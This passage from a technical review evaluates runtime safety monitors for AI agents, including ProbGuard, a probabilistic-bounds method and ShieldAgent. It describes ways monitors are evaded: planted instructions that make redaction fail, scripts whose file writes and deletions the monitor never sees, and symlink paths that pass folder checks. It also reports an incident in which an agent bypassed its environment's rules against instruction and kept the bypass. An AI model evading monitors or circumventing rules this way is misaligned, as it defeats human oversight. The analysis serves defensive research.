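The other experiments used Apollo, the self-driving software from the AgentSpec tests. Apollo's controller is not a language model, so these results show how well ProbGuard predicts a car's behaviour but provide little evidence about agents that use language models. The researchers took traffic laws from LawBreaker, an earlier project that expressed them as formulas, and ran scenarios in which the car breaks a law or collides with something. They measured the time between ProbGuard's first warning and the violation.

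They also ran REDriver, an earlier monitor for self-driving cars. REDriver calculates how far the car is from breaking a rule and warns when this margin falls below a threshold. Wang and colleagues object that these margins are hard to compare, because one rule may concern speed in kilometres per hour and another distance in metres. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, so a single threshold means the same thing for every rule.

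The table gives average warning times in seconds and ProbGuard's false-alarm rate at each threshold. REDriver's results use 1.2, the most sensitive of its three settings.

| Rule | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 (0% false alarms) | θ = 0.5 (75%) | θ = 0.7 (100%) | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Law 38, part 2 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Law 51, part 5 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
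| 4. Law 51, part 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| 5. Law 51, part 5 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| 7. Law 53 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The abstract mentions warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation. That figure comes from the setting with a 100% false-alarm rate, where the monitor also warned in every safe run, so its warnings did not help distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. An alarm that sounded at the start of every journey would also detect every violation, and would give even earlier warnings.

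Only θ = 0.3 produced no false alarms. The paper counts all seven scenarios at that setting as successful detections, but the results are mixed. In four scenarios, the warning came 6 to 16 seconds before the violation, which is enough time to brake or change the route. In the other three, it came less than a second before. The collision warning in scenario 3 came 0.34 seconds ahead, and a car driving at 50 km/h covers almost five metres in that time. The warning in scenario 4 came 0.01 seconds ahead, which is too late for any response.

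ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 warned earlier than REDriver's most sensitive setting in two scenarios, at the same time in two, and later in three. Its clearest advantage was in scenario 6, where it predicted a collision more than 12 seconds ahead, compared with less than 2 seconds for REDriver. ProbGuard looks much better against REDriver's two less sensitive settings, which gave no advance warning in scenarios 1, 2 and 4. But a fair ranking would need settings at which both systems raise the same number of false alarms.

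The estimates for scenario 3, a left turn across oncoming traffic, help explain why the threshold matters so much. If the car is moving very slowly and nothing with priority is ahead, the model estimates a 47.15% risk of an eventual collision. If the car is moving faster, the risk is 41.58%, according to the first version of the paper. If an oncoming vehicle has priority and the car keeps moving, the risk is 56.78%. The probabilities of staying safe are therefore about 0.53, 0.58 and 0.43.

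At θ = 0.7, all three states trigger a warning, even the one with a slow car and no priority traffic ahead. At θ = 0.3, none does, so the monitor warns only when the situation is worse. At θ = 0.5, the monitor separates the dangerous state from the others, but so narrowly that an estimation error of a few percentage points could put a state on the wrong side of the threshold. The model predicts that nearly half of all left turns in this scenario will end badly, whatever the car does next. This makes sense for a scenario that the researchers designed to cause collisions, but it makes the states hard for the monitor to tell apart. More predicates, such as ones for the distance and speed of the oncoming vehicle, might separate the cases better.

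### The time each check takes

In the first version of the paper, running the model checker took about 430 milliseconds per decision, and everything else took less than a millisecond. The model checker's delay is short compared with the time a language model needs to plan a step, but too long for a car's control loop.

The chain doesn't change during a run, so ProbGuard can calculate the probability for every abstract state in advance and store the results in a table. The monitor then only looks up the current state. With this cache, a decision took between 5 and 8 milliseconds for the smallest models, 13 for a model with eight states and 29 for one with sixteen. In the latest version, the delay is below 50 milliseconds for the household robot. For driving, it averages 101 milliseconds with models of 3 to 11 states, and the countdown adds slightly to this.

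Wang and colleagues consider 100 milliseconds acceptable because the monitor doesn't need to check the car at every control cycle. They suggest checking every 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. At that rate, the warnings that the table lists as 0.34 and 0.01 seconds ahead of a violation could easily arrive after it.

The models are also very small. Ten predicates allow 1,024 states, and a computer could easily store a table for that many. The difficulty would be collecting enough runs to estimate what happens in each state.

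### How many runs a guarantee needs

*ProbGuard* includes a theorem about the accuracy of the learned chain. It uses the notion of being "probably approximately correct", usually shortened to PAC. If $p$ is the true probability that a run stays safe and $\hat p$ is the estimate from the learned chain, the theorem promises that

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

once there is enough data. "Approximately" refers to the permitted error $\varepsilon$. "Probably" refers to $\delta$, the chance that the recorded runs happen to be so unrepresentative that the error is larger. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth.

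The proof has two steps and relies on existing results about learning Markov chains. The first step shows that if the agent has visited a state often enough, the observed frequency of each transition from that state is probably close to its true probability. This has to hold for all states at once, so the proof divides the permitted chance of failure equally among them.

The second step shows how far errors in single transitions can change the final answer. Small errors can grow, because a run passes through many transitions. In the simple example of a working agent near the beginning, changing the risk per step from 2% to 4% raised the risk per task from 10% to 18%, so the error grew about fourfold. The proof uses a number $B$, calculated from the learned chain, that limits this growth. Leaving out constants and a factor that depends on the observed frequencies, the number of visits required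 for each state is proportional to

$$\frac{B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2\,|S|}{\delta}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many visits. The number of states itself has little effect on this formula, but the requirement applies to every state, including those that the agent seldom enters. If a dangerous state occurs in one run out of a hundred, collecting 300 visits to it may take 30,000 runs.

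ProbGuard's learning algorithm is supposed to collect traces until it meets this bound, but in the experiments the researchers stopped at 30. For the household tasks, the bound would have required 185 to 1,016 traces for the weaker of the two guarantees they consider, and 530 to 100,000 for the stronger. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the models that produced the results above.

The estimates can still be useful, because bounds of this kind cover the worst case and a model often becomes useful long before it meets them. The household results are direct evidence that the warnings from these models prevented accidents. However, the researchers can't claim a known limit on the error of any particular estimate.

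In the stove example, even if the model did meet the bound with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an estimate of 0.86 would mean only that the true probability probably lies between 0.76 and 0.96. The threshold of 0.9 is inside this range, so we couldn't tell from the guarantee whether the alert was justified. To tell, we would need a permitted error below 0.04, which takes about six times as much data as an error of 0.1.

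Suppose a developer ignored the Markov chain and just counted how many of 30 runs stayed safe. If 26 did, the estimated probability of staying safe would be 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.96. A Markov chain can use the same data more efficiently, because one run contains many transitions and different runs share states, but only if those states capture what matters for the future.

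### What the states leave out

The theorem assumes that the agent behaves as a Markov chain over the chosen abstract states. This is doubtful for a language model, whose next action can depend on the earlier history of its task.

Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. In half of the recorded runs, it went to fetch a package from the porch and always came back in time. In the other half, it went to help the user carry groceries and stayed safe in only 72% of cases. The abstract state is the same for both errands, so ProbGuard would learn the average probability of staying safe, 0.86. A threshold of 0.9 would trigger an alert for both errands, although the trip to the porch is harmless. A threshold of 0.8 would trigger no alert for either, although the grocery trip's probability is below it. Collecting more runs wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of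 0.86 more precise.

The countdown records how much time remains, but the problem persists because, in the learned chain, the agent still behaves the same way however long it has been waiting. For example, suppose the car starts after 10 steps at nine recorded green lights, but is stuck at a tenth and never starts within the limit of 100. It then starts in about 4.7% of the steps it spends waiting. The model would therefore predict only a 0.8% chance of waiting through all 100 steps, although this happened at one light in ten. After 50 steps, anyone looking at the records would conclude that the car was stuck, but the model would still predict only about a 9% chance of a violation.

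A developer can add predicates for missing information, such as the kind of errand or whether the car has been still for more than 20 steps. But each added predicate divides the same data among more states, and 30 traces leave little data for each state. Learning the states, as TriCEGAR does, would reduce the work of choosing predicates but would still require data.

Warnings also change the behavior that ProbGuard models. It learns its chain from earlier runs, which did not include the warnings it now adds to the language model's input. If the robot responds to a warning by heading back to the kitchen, it is still in the abstract state "away with the stove on", and the estimate is still 0.86. The monitor will keep warning the robot unless a predicate records that it is on its way back. A prompt injection could have the opposite effect, making a run dangerous while the estimate still indicates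 that it is safe.

The probabilities also depend on which inputs are used to collect the runs. The algorithm gives each possible input the same chance of being chosen, unless the developer supplies a better distribution. If users ask for fried food much more often than it came up in the test runs, the probabilities will not match actual use.

### Manual work

The first version of the paper claims that ProbGuard requires less manual work than AgentSpec, because software can generate the formal property from a description of the unsafe state, whereas someone has to write AgentSpec's rules by hand. The paper also claims that ProbGuard saves 12% of tokens on average, because early intervention avoids some unnecessary calls to the model.

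The first claim holds in a limited sense. Once the robot's software can report which objects are in the microwave and whether it is on, a developer can write one line that forbids running the microwave with a fork inside. The line describes only the bad outcome. With AgentSpec, the developer would also have to find the actions that could lead to that outcome, such as putting the fork in or switching the microwave on, and choose a response for each.

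But the descriptions of unsafe states came from benchmarks, whose designers had already written them. A company with an agent for e-mail or payments would have to write its own, as it would for AgentSpec.

ProbGuard also needs code that AgentSpec doesn't. For each new domain, a developer writes functions that turn observations into abstract states and back, list the possible states, decide which transitions are possible and identify the unsafe states. In the latest version, these functions take 200 to 250 lines of Python per domain. AgentSpec's 12 household rules would take about 60 lines at five lines each, plus the Python functions behind their predicates. The paper's figures don't show which is less work.

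Collecting the runs is additional work. In the first version, the researchers learned a separate chain for each task or environment, so a robot that could do fifty tasks would need fifty sets of traces. The traces also have to include behaviour that leads to accidents, or the model will assign it a probability only through smoothing. Researchers can let a simulated robot burn food repeatedly, but nobody would let a real agent send confidential files to strangers to measure how often it happens.

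If the developer replaces the agent's language model, AgentSpec's rule about pouring water stays the same, because water still damages a laptop. ProbGuard's probabilities, however, describe how the old model behaved, so the developer has to collect new runs before relying on those probabilities again.

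## Bounding the risk when the checks themselves are uncertain

ProbGuard estimates what may happen later in a run. The present state can also be uncertain. For instance, the predicate that checks whether a file contains personal data may be a classifier that makes mistakes. FORGE's Datalog policies cannot represent this uncertainty. Palumbo and colleagues let developers call a classifier from inside a rule, but every fact is either true or false, and they assume that the facts the monitor receives are correct.

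Solko-Breslin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities published a method in June 2026 that keeps the probabilities. For each proposed action, their monitor calculates how high the probability of a violation could be, given what the developer knows about the classifiers. It blocks the action if that probability is above a limit, τ.

### Two messages below the cut-off

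In one example, a FORGE policy forbids calling an outside service if the call depends on a message about XYZ Corp. The user has sent the agent two messages. One contains unreleased revenue figures for "Project Horizon", and the other asks for a press release for "our upcoming investor call". Neither names the company, so a classifier gives the first a 0.45 probability of being about XYZ Corp and the second 0.25. The agent is about to send the figures to an outside service for a summary, and this call depends on both messages.

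A monitor that accepts only true or false needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, both messages count as harmless and the call goes ahead. But one sensitive message is enough to violate the policy, and if the two are independent, the probability that at least one is sensitive is

$$1 - 0.55 \times 0.75 = 0.5875$$

or about 0.59.

But the two messages may not be independent. If the second message is about XYZ Corp only when the first is too, the probability that at least one is sensitive is 0.45. If they are never both about XYZ Corp, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. Without information about the correlation, we know only that the probability is between 0.45 and 0.70. The new method uses 0.70, so with τ = 0.5 it blocks the call. This may be a false alarm, because two messages from one conversation are quite likely to concern the same company, which would put the true probability near 0.45.

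Lowering the cut-off for single messages wouldn't solve the problem. A cut-off of 0.4 would block this call, but it would also block a call that depended only on the first message, whose risk of 0.45 is acceptable under τ = 0.5. And it would still allow a call that depended on five messages with a probability of 0.15 each, even though the total risk can reach 0.75.

### From commands to a graph of facts

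The method starts with Datalog facts that have probabilities, or lower and upper bounds if the developer doesn't know the exact values. In a second example, an employee asks an agent to remove the sensitive parts of one file, combine it with another and send the result to an outside vendor. The agent runs four commands, which redact a.txt and save the result as i1.txt, join b.txt and i1.txt into i2.txt, copy i2.txt to res.txt, and send res.txt to the vendor.

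A classifier has examined the two original files, and earlier results suggest how often the redaction tool fails. Together with rules for the commands, this gives the following program:

```
0.9::sensitive(a).   0.2::sensitive(b).   0.1::redact_fail.

sensitive(i1)  :- sensitive(a), redact_fail.
sensitive(i2)  :- sensitive(i1).
sensitive(i2)  :- sensitive(b).
sensitive(res) :- sensitive(i2).
```

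The redacted file is sensitive if the original was sensitive and the redaction failed. The combined file is sensitive if either of its parts is, and the copy is sensitive if the combined file is. A developer has to assign each command to one of five types: copying data, merging data, redacting data, creating a clean file, or creating a sensitive file.

The monitor then builds a derivation graph, which links every derived fact to the facts it comes from. If a rule has more than two conditions, or a fact has more than two sources, the software adds intermediate facts until each derived fact depends directly on at most two others. This makes the later calculation possible.

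### The worst case over all joint distributions

To find the highest possible risk, the method considers every way in which the facts could be correlated. For the two messages, there are four possible cases: both are sensitive, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Call their probabilities $p_{11}$, $p_{10}$, $p_{01}$ and $p_{00}$. They can't be negative, and they have to satisfy

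$$p_{11} + p_{10} = 0.45, \qquad p_{11} + p_{01} = 0.25, \qquad p_{11} + p_{10} + p_{01} + p_{00} = 1$$

The risk is $p_{11} + p_{10} + p_{01} = 0.70 - p_{11}$. It reaches its maximum of 0.70 when $p_{11}$ is zero. Maximising a sum under such conditions is called linear programming, and standard software can find the exact answer.

In the file example, the redacted file's probability of being sensitive is highest, at 0.1, if the tool fails only on sensitive files. The combined file's risk is highest if the redacted file and b.txt are never both sensitive, which gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30. Assuming independence would give 0.272. A company that blocks every transfer with a risk of at least 30% would block this one under the worst-case calculation but allow it under independence.

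The gap is small here but can be much larger. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file, assuming independence gives a failure probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But the tool will probably miss the same name both times, so the risk is still 0.1.

The exact calculation is hard to scale because the linear program has one unknown for each combination of true and false values, so each additional fact doubles the number of unknowns. The file example has six facts and therefore 64 combinations. With 30 facts, there are over a billion. Many combinations are impossible because they contradict the rules, but the number of possible ones still doubles with each new file or tool whose state is uncertain.

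### A smaller problem whose answer is never too low

Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore replace the full list of combinations with a table of pairs. For any two facts $u$ and $v$, the entry $M_{uv}$ stands for the probability that both are true, and an extra row holds the probabilities of the single facts. For 30 facts, the table has 496 different entries.

Pairs are enough to express the rules because each derived fact depends on at most two others. If a file is sensitive when $u$ or $v$ is true, its probability is

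$$P(u) + P(v) - M_{uv}$$

and if both have to be true, it is simply $M_{uv}$.

The entries can't be arbitrary numbers. If we give each fact a weight, add up the weights of the true facts and square the sum, the result can't be negative, and neither can its average. We can compute this average from the table's entries, so every genuine table must give a nonnegative average for any choice of weights. A table that meets this condition is called positive semidefinite, and finding the highest risk among such tables is a semidefinite program. The time needed to solve it grows polynomially with the number of facts, not exponentially.

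The proof that the answer is never too low is short. Take any joint distribution that the exact linear program allows. Its pair probabilities form a table that meets all the conditions of the semidefinite program and has the same risk. The semidefinite program therefore searches all the genuine distributions, and possibly some tables that no distribution could produce. Adding candidates can raise a maximum but can't lower it, so

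$$R_{\text{exact}} \le R_{\text{relaxed}}$$

If the relaxed answer is below τ, the true worst case is too. But the monitor may sometimes block an action that the exact calculation would allow.

The conditions determine how much too high the answer is. As printed in the paper, they don't require pair probabilities to be at least zero. For the two messages, $M_{12}$ could then be about −0.10, and the calculated risk would be 0.80 instead of 0.70. Adding the missing requirement brings the risk back to 0.70. The researchers' software probably includes this requirement, because their experimental results are very close to the exact bounds.

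A developer who knows something about the correlations can add it as a condition. For example, if the two messages are positively correlated, they are both sensitive at least as often as if they were independent, so the highest possible risk falls from 0.70 to 0.59.

### Estimating a tool's failure rate from tests

The worst-case calculation depends on the probabilities it starts from. To obtain one for a redaction tool, an engineer can test it on files whose sensitive contents are known. If the tool never fails in 100 tests, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. With a true rate of $u$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-u)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives

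$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

so the engineer can use an upper limit of about 3%, with 95% confidence. If there were some failures, the limit is the rate at which so few would occur only 5% of the time. This is known as the Clopper-Pearson interval. One failure in 100 tests gives a limit of about 4.7%, and ten failures give about 16%.

If the 10% failure rate in the file example came from ten failures in 100 tests, the bound on the leak should use 16% instead. This raises the worst case from 0.30 to 0.36, which can affect a decision.

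Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so if a policy relies on ten tools, the chance that at least one limit is too low could be as high as 50%. To be 95% confident in all ten limits, the engineer would need 99.5% confidence in each, which raises the limit for a tool with no failures in 100 tests from 3% to about 5%. The proof covers the step from the limits to the final risk, but not the tests that produced the limits.

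The tests also have to resemble the agent's actual work. A tool that fails on 3% of files overall may fail on every scanned document, and an agent that handles only scanned documents would then leak far more than the bound allows. Classifier scores have to be accurate too, because the method protects against unknown correlations but not against wrong scores. A score of 0.45 is usable as a probability only if about 45% of the messages with that score are sensitive.

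### Praline, the earlier method

The method builds on Praline, a version of Datalog presented in *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025). (This Wang is Jingbo Wang of Purdue University, not the author of AgentSpec.) Praline lets a programmer specify some of the correlations between facts and leave others open, and it calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of each conclusion. In an invented medical example, a patient has chest pain, which makes abnormal test results more likely. Assuming independence gives a 0.07% probability of heart disease, but the true value lies between 1.5% and 2.1%.

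Wang and colleagues first tried exact optimisation on 30 programs, but only 12 finished within three hours. Their faster algorithm starts with rough bounds, then repeatedly uses a solver to check whether tighter ones are still consistent with the known probabilities. In one of their examples, it narrows the range from 0.29–0.47 to 0.34–0.42. It finished all 30 programs, 60% in under ten seconds, but the largest took about 24 minutes. That is acceptable for analysing a program before release, but a monitor has to return a result while the agent is waiting.

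### Experiments

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested their method on recorded runs from two agent benchmarks. They took 197 runs from InterCode-NL2Bash, in which an agent writes shell commands, and added a step that sends the final output to someone else. They took another 377 from ATBench, which already contains such transfers. They also used six of Praline's own tasks, which analyse whether cryptographic software could leak secrets through a side channel.

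The researchers compared four methods. The first applied a fixed cut-off to each probability, using whichever cut-off worked best on each benchmark. The second, Monte Carlo simulation, set each fact to true or false at random 10,000 times, assuming the facts were independent, and counted the violations. The other two were Praline and the semidefinite program. Solvers had 15 seconds, after which the monitor used a looser bound if one was available.

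The table gives the results for τ = 0.5. "Security" is the share of risky runs that the method blocked, and "utility" is the share of its blocks that were justified.

| Method | InterCode: security / utility | ATBench: security / utility | Side channels: security / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-offs | 70.2% / 100% | 95.0% / 100% | 14.3% / 100% |
| Monte Carlo | 70.2% / 100% | 91.9% / 100% | 81.0% / 100% |
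| Praline | 100% / 97.9% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Semidefinite program | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

These figures are less impressive than they look because of how risky runs are defined. For InterCode and ATBench, a run is risky if the exact linear program gives a worst case above τ. For the side-channel tasks, where the exact program was too large, the researchers used Praline's answer without a time limit. The semidefinite program can't give a lower answer than the exact one, so its 100% security on the agent benchmarks confirms the proof but doesn't measure actual leaks. Monte Carlo's 70.2% means that in about three in ten cases where the worst case exceeded 0.5, the estimate under independence did not, rather than that Monte Carlo would miss three leaks in ten.

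The researchers also generated the classifier and redaction probabilities for the two agent benchmarks at random, and they left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact calculation would have taken too long. The experiment is good evidence that the relaxed bound is close to the exact one for short runs, but it doesn't show how often real classifiers would lead the monitor to block useful work.

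The advantage over Praline is mainly speed. The average calculation took 0.22 seconds instead of 1.0 on InterCode, and 0.30 instead of 7.2 on ATBench. Praline was faster on the side-channel tasks, at 0.33 seconds compared with 1.9, because the known correlations there add many conditions to the semidefinite program. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Praline, because Solko-Breslin and colleagues ran it with the solvers SCIP and Z3, while its developers used Gurobi and Cvc5. The two are nearly equal in accuracy. At τ = 0.8 on ATBench, Praline's utility was slightly higher, at 99.6% compared with 98.3%.

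Another test on InterCode shows that assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. The researchers declared all the input files positively correlated and all the redaction failures independent. At τ = 0.2, only 60.6% of Monte Carlo's blocks were justified, compared with 98.2% for the semidefinite program. When sensitive files tend to occur together, the chance that at least one of several files is sensitive is lower than if they were independent. But the correlation in this test must have been stronger than the paper's general definition requires. That definition includes independence as a limiting case, so the worst case under it could never be lower than an estimate that assumes independence.

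### An attacker who can influence the errors

The calculation covers every possible correlation between errors, but it takes the rate of each error as given. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker may know the failure rates but can't change them. They say this assumption could be justified if the classifiers read only trusted material or are robust against the changes an attacker could make, but they don't test either condition.

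The assumption is more plausible for some checks than for others. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent encode a confidential price list before sending it. A classifier might find nothing suspicious in the encoded text, but in this method it examines the original file, which the company wrote itself. If the developer has classed the encoding command as one that copies data, the encoded copy inherits the original's probability, so the attacker gains nothing by encoding the file.

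Redaction is a weaker point, because it is the step that lowers the calculated risk. A planted instruction might make the agent put a space between all the letters in a.txt before redacting it. The redaction tool could then miss every name in the file, even if it passed its tests on ordinary text. The monitor would still use a failure rate of 0.1 and calculate a risk of 0.30, although the true risk would be at least 0.9. The attacker may not have to change the file. If there are hundreds of files, the tool may always fail on some of them, and its average failure rate doesn't apply to a file that the attacker picked because the tool fails on it.

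Training a classifier against particular tricks helps only with those tricks. A developer who doubts the assumption can set the upper limit of a tool's failure rate to 1 whenever an attacker might have influenced its input. This makes the bound valid again, but redacting the file no longer lowers the calculated risk. In the example, the worst-case risk becomes 1, so the monitor blocks the transfer.

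### Long runs and unfamiliar commands

Worst-case bounds also become less useful as a run gets longer. If an agent combines 20 files, each with a 5% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive could be anything from 5% to 100%. It would be 64% if the files were independent. The method uses 100%, so it blocks the transfer at any threshold below that. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can approach 1 in long runs even if each probability is small. The developer can narrow the range by specifying known correlations, such as those between files in the same folder. Otherwise, the monitor has to stop the agent or ask the user, who may soon approve everything out of habit.

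If the monitor evaluates each transfer separately, small risks can add up, as they do with shields. If τ = 0.3, four transfers that each have a risk of 0.25 would all pass, although the probability of at least one leak could be as high as 1. To avoid this, the developer has to write the policy so that the unsafe condition covers all the files sent so far.

The graph's accuracy also depends on the rules for the commands. Copying a file is easy to describe, but even InterCode's simple runs include commands such as `xargs`, which runs other commands, and the researchers had to model these by hand. Agents often write their own Python or shell scripts, which no developer can classify in advance. If a rule treats a script's output as a clean file when the script has copied confidential data into it, the calculated risk is zero. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that future software could model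 scripts automatically and include its uncertainty about them in the calculation.

### ShieldAgent's weighted rules

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses probability differently, to decide how much each rule should count. ShieldAgent is an agent that checks another agent's actions, mainly on websites. Before use, GPT-4o extracts rules from laws and company handbooks, translates them into temporal logic, removes duplicates and makes vague rules more specific. The software then groups the rules by the action they concern. For example, one rule from the handbook of the software company GitLab forbids deleting confidential data without authorisation.

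When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that action and plans how to check their predicates. It can search the run's history, ask a model yes-or-no questions or call a content filter. It then marks each predicate true or false, and ordinary code checks which rules the action would break.

The final decision compares two cases, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't. Each rule $r$ has a weight $\theta_r$, and the probability of a case is

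$$P = \frac{1}{Z}\,\exp\Big(\sum_{r \text{ obeyed}} \theta_r\Big)$$

where the sum covers the rules that the case obeys and $Z$ scales the results. ShieldAgent allows the action if its probability exceeds that of not acting by at least ε, a margin that the user sets. It learns the weights from runs labelled safe or unsafe.

Suppose the ban on deleting confidential data has a weight of 2, and a rule requiring the agent to carry out deletions requested by users has a weight of 3. A user without authorisation asks for a deletion. Carrying it out obeys only the second rule, and refusing obeys only the first. If $Z$ makes the two probabilities add up to 1, the probability is 0.73 for deleting and 0.27 for refusing. With ε = 0, the difference of 0.46 is enough for ShieldAgent to allow the deletion, although it breaks the ban. Chen and colleagues chose adjustable weights because some of the extracted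 rules are wrong or unimportant, and enforcing all of them strictly could cause many false alarms.

The 0.73 in this example reflects the relative weights of two rules, not a 73% chance that the deletion is safe, and training on different examples would change it. The calculation also leaves out uncertainty about the predicates, because ShieldAgent has already set each one to true or false. If it checked the two messages about XYZ Corp one at a time, it would probably mark both as harmless, just as a fixed cut-off does. ShieldAgent's score therefore isn't an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and a developer can't use ε to keep the risk below, say, 5%.

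Unlike Solko-Breslin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues tested against violations that people had checked. They collected 1,555 safe and 1,555 unsafe runs in six web environments, including a shop, a forum and GitLab. They produced the unsafe runs by planting misleading examples in the agent's memory or manipulating web pages, and human annotators reviewed the labels. The table averages the results for the two attacks.

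| Method | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy in one prompt | 74.6% | 7.1% | 6.5 s |
| GPT-4o checking each rule separately | 81.8% | 16.6% | 77.7 s |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 60.5 s |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 32.5 s |

The ShieldAgent abstract reports an 11.3% improvement over earlier methods, which matches the relative gain over checking each rule separately. The gain over GuardAgent, the best alternative, is about 8 percentage points. The claimed 58.2% reduction in running time is also relative to checking each rule separately, and using a single prompt is still five times as fast as ShieldAgent. If safe and unsafe runs count equally in the results, ShieldAgent missed about 13% of the unsafe runs.

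ShieldAgent also had the highest accuracy on three existing benchmarks, at 86.9% to 94.1%. According to a table caption, the researchers altered the detailed figures for one of them, AgentHarm, by 0.1 in an alternating pattern. They give no reason, but the change is too small to affect the ranking.

In a live test, ShieldAgent checked each step and gave the agent feedback. The share of completed GitLab tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a rule. ShieldAgent helped more than the other methods in all six environments, and the highest compliance was 80.5%, for tasks with maps.

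## What the systems guarantee, and on what conditions

A monitor's guarantee covers only its verdicts. FORGE, for example, blocks every action for which its rules derive a denial, but this prevents a leak only if the rules are right and the records are complete. The table lists each system's guarantee and the conditions under which that guarantee prevents harm. Every system also needs all actions with an effect to pass through its monitor, so the last column omits that condition.

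| System | What it checks, and when | Who supplies the rules or states | Response to a violation | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | An action, its result or the finished run, at each of these points | Developer or language model | Stops, asks the user, replans or inserts an action | A rule's response follows whenever its trigger and predicates hold | A rule covers the harm; predicates are right; user or model responds well |
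| Progent | Tool and arguments, before the call | Developer and language model | Refuses the call | No call runs unless a rule allows it | Allowed calls are harmless; planted text doesn't loosen the rules |
| Cedar at Amazon's gateway | Caller, tool and arguments, before the call | Administrator | Refuses the call | No call passes without a permit or against a ban that applies | Permits are narrow enough; bans evaluate without errors |
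| FORGE | An action and what it may depend on, before it runs | Developer | Refuses and suggests a remedy | No action runs if the rules derive a denial | Recorded facts and links are complete |
| Agent-C | A call and the trace so far, before the call | Developer or language model | Has the model write another call | Every run that ends normally has obeyed the rules | Rules match the policy; tools report the true state |
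| VeriGuard | Values extracted from an action, before it runs | Language model; user confirms | Blocks, warns or both | The policy code meets its formal conditions for every input | Conditions match the user's intention; values are right |
| AgentGuard | Chances of success and failure, after an action | Developer lists states; logs give probabilities | Raises an alarm or runs a callback | None about the agent; results are exact for the learned model | Model contains all actions and correct probabilities |
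| ProbGuard | Chance of staying safe, after an action | Expert chooses predicates; recorded runs give probabilities | Warns the model or stops the run | With enough data, the estimate is probably close to the truth | Agent is a Markov chain over these states and behaves as it did in the recordings |
| Baheri and Wei's shield | Risk for the whole task, before an action | Developer lists possible results; logs give ranges | Removes permission | Risk stays below a limit for any agent, if the ranges are right | List is complete; predicates capture the relevant past |
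| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | Highest possible risk of a violation, before an action | Developer models commands and tests tools | Blocks the action | The true risk is no higher than the calculated bound | Error rates are right and attackers can't change them |
| ShieldAgent | Weighted rules, before an action | Language model; labelled runs give weights | Blocks or gives feedback | None on the probability of harm | Rules, predicates and weights are right |

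### Every effect passes through the monitor

A monitor can record an action but miss some of its effects. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that, much like Agent-C, uses an SMT solver to check rules about the order of events. One rule required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script, `secure_archive.py`, which wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original. The monitor raised no alarm because it recorded only the call to the script, not the write or the deletion.

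An agent may also find a workaround that the designers overlooked. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a reported incident in which an agent got around the rules of its task environment against an explicit instruction and kept the bypass for later use.

A developer can't detect this failure from the monitor's log alone, because an action that bypasses the monitor leaves no entry. The developer has to compare the log with records from elsewhere. If the bank statement lists 41 payments and the monitor approved only 40, one payment bypassed the monitor.

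### The predicates are right about the world

AgentSpec depends on Python functions for this, FORGE on recorded facts, and VeriGuard on values that a model extracts. Progent and Cedar are less exposed because they read the arguments directly, but an argument can also be misleading. In one of Zabolotnii's tests, a check compared the file path in the agent's request with a list of permitted folders. It allowed all 12 requests in which the path was a symbolic link (an alias for another file) that led outside those folders.

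Zabolotnii also tested a stricter set of checks for a coding agent, meant to catch writes outside permitted folders, embedded passwords and changes that disable software tests. After some repairs, the checks stopped all 87 harmful changes that Zabolotnii had collected. A model from another company, given only the policy and a public description of the checks, then wrote 79 more, and 35 got through. Some of these were debatable, such as placeholder passwords that the scanner ignores by design. Without the debatable ones, the checks still missed 16 of the 62 changes they were supposed to catch, including passwords split across several lines.

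A weighted sum of the detectors' results let exactly the same changes through, even with the best weights found in hindsight. Combining detectors differently does not make up for a missing one.

Incorrect inputs can also make a monitor refuse legitimate work. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench. Without safeguards, the agent made a forbidden change to the database in 11.1% of conversations. Im tested three kinds of safeguard, which checked evidence, asked for corrections or handed the case to a person, but none reduced this rate by a statistically significant amount. In the conversations Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because the evidence summary they received omitted the order's status and the customer's authentication.

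People usually discover wrong refusals because tasks fail and users complain. A wrong permission looks like any other permission in the log, so someone has to examine the outcome to find it, for example by searching sent files for customer data.

### The rules cover the harm

Every system in the table depends on somebody having described the harm, the unsafe states or the permitted work.

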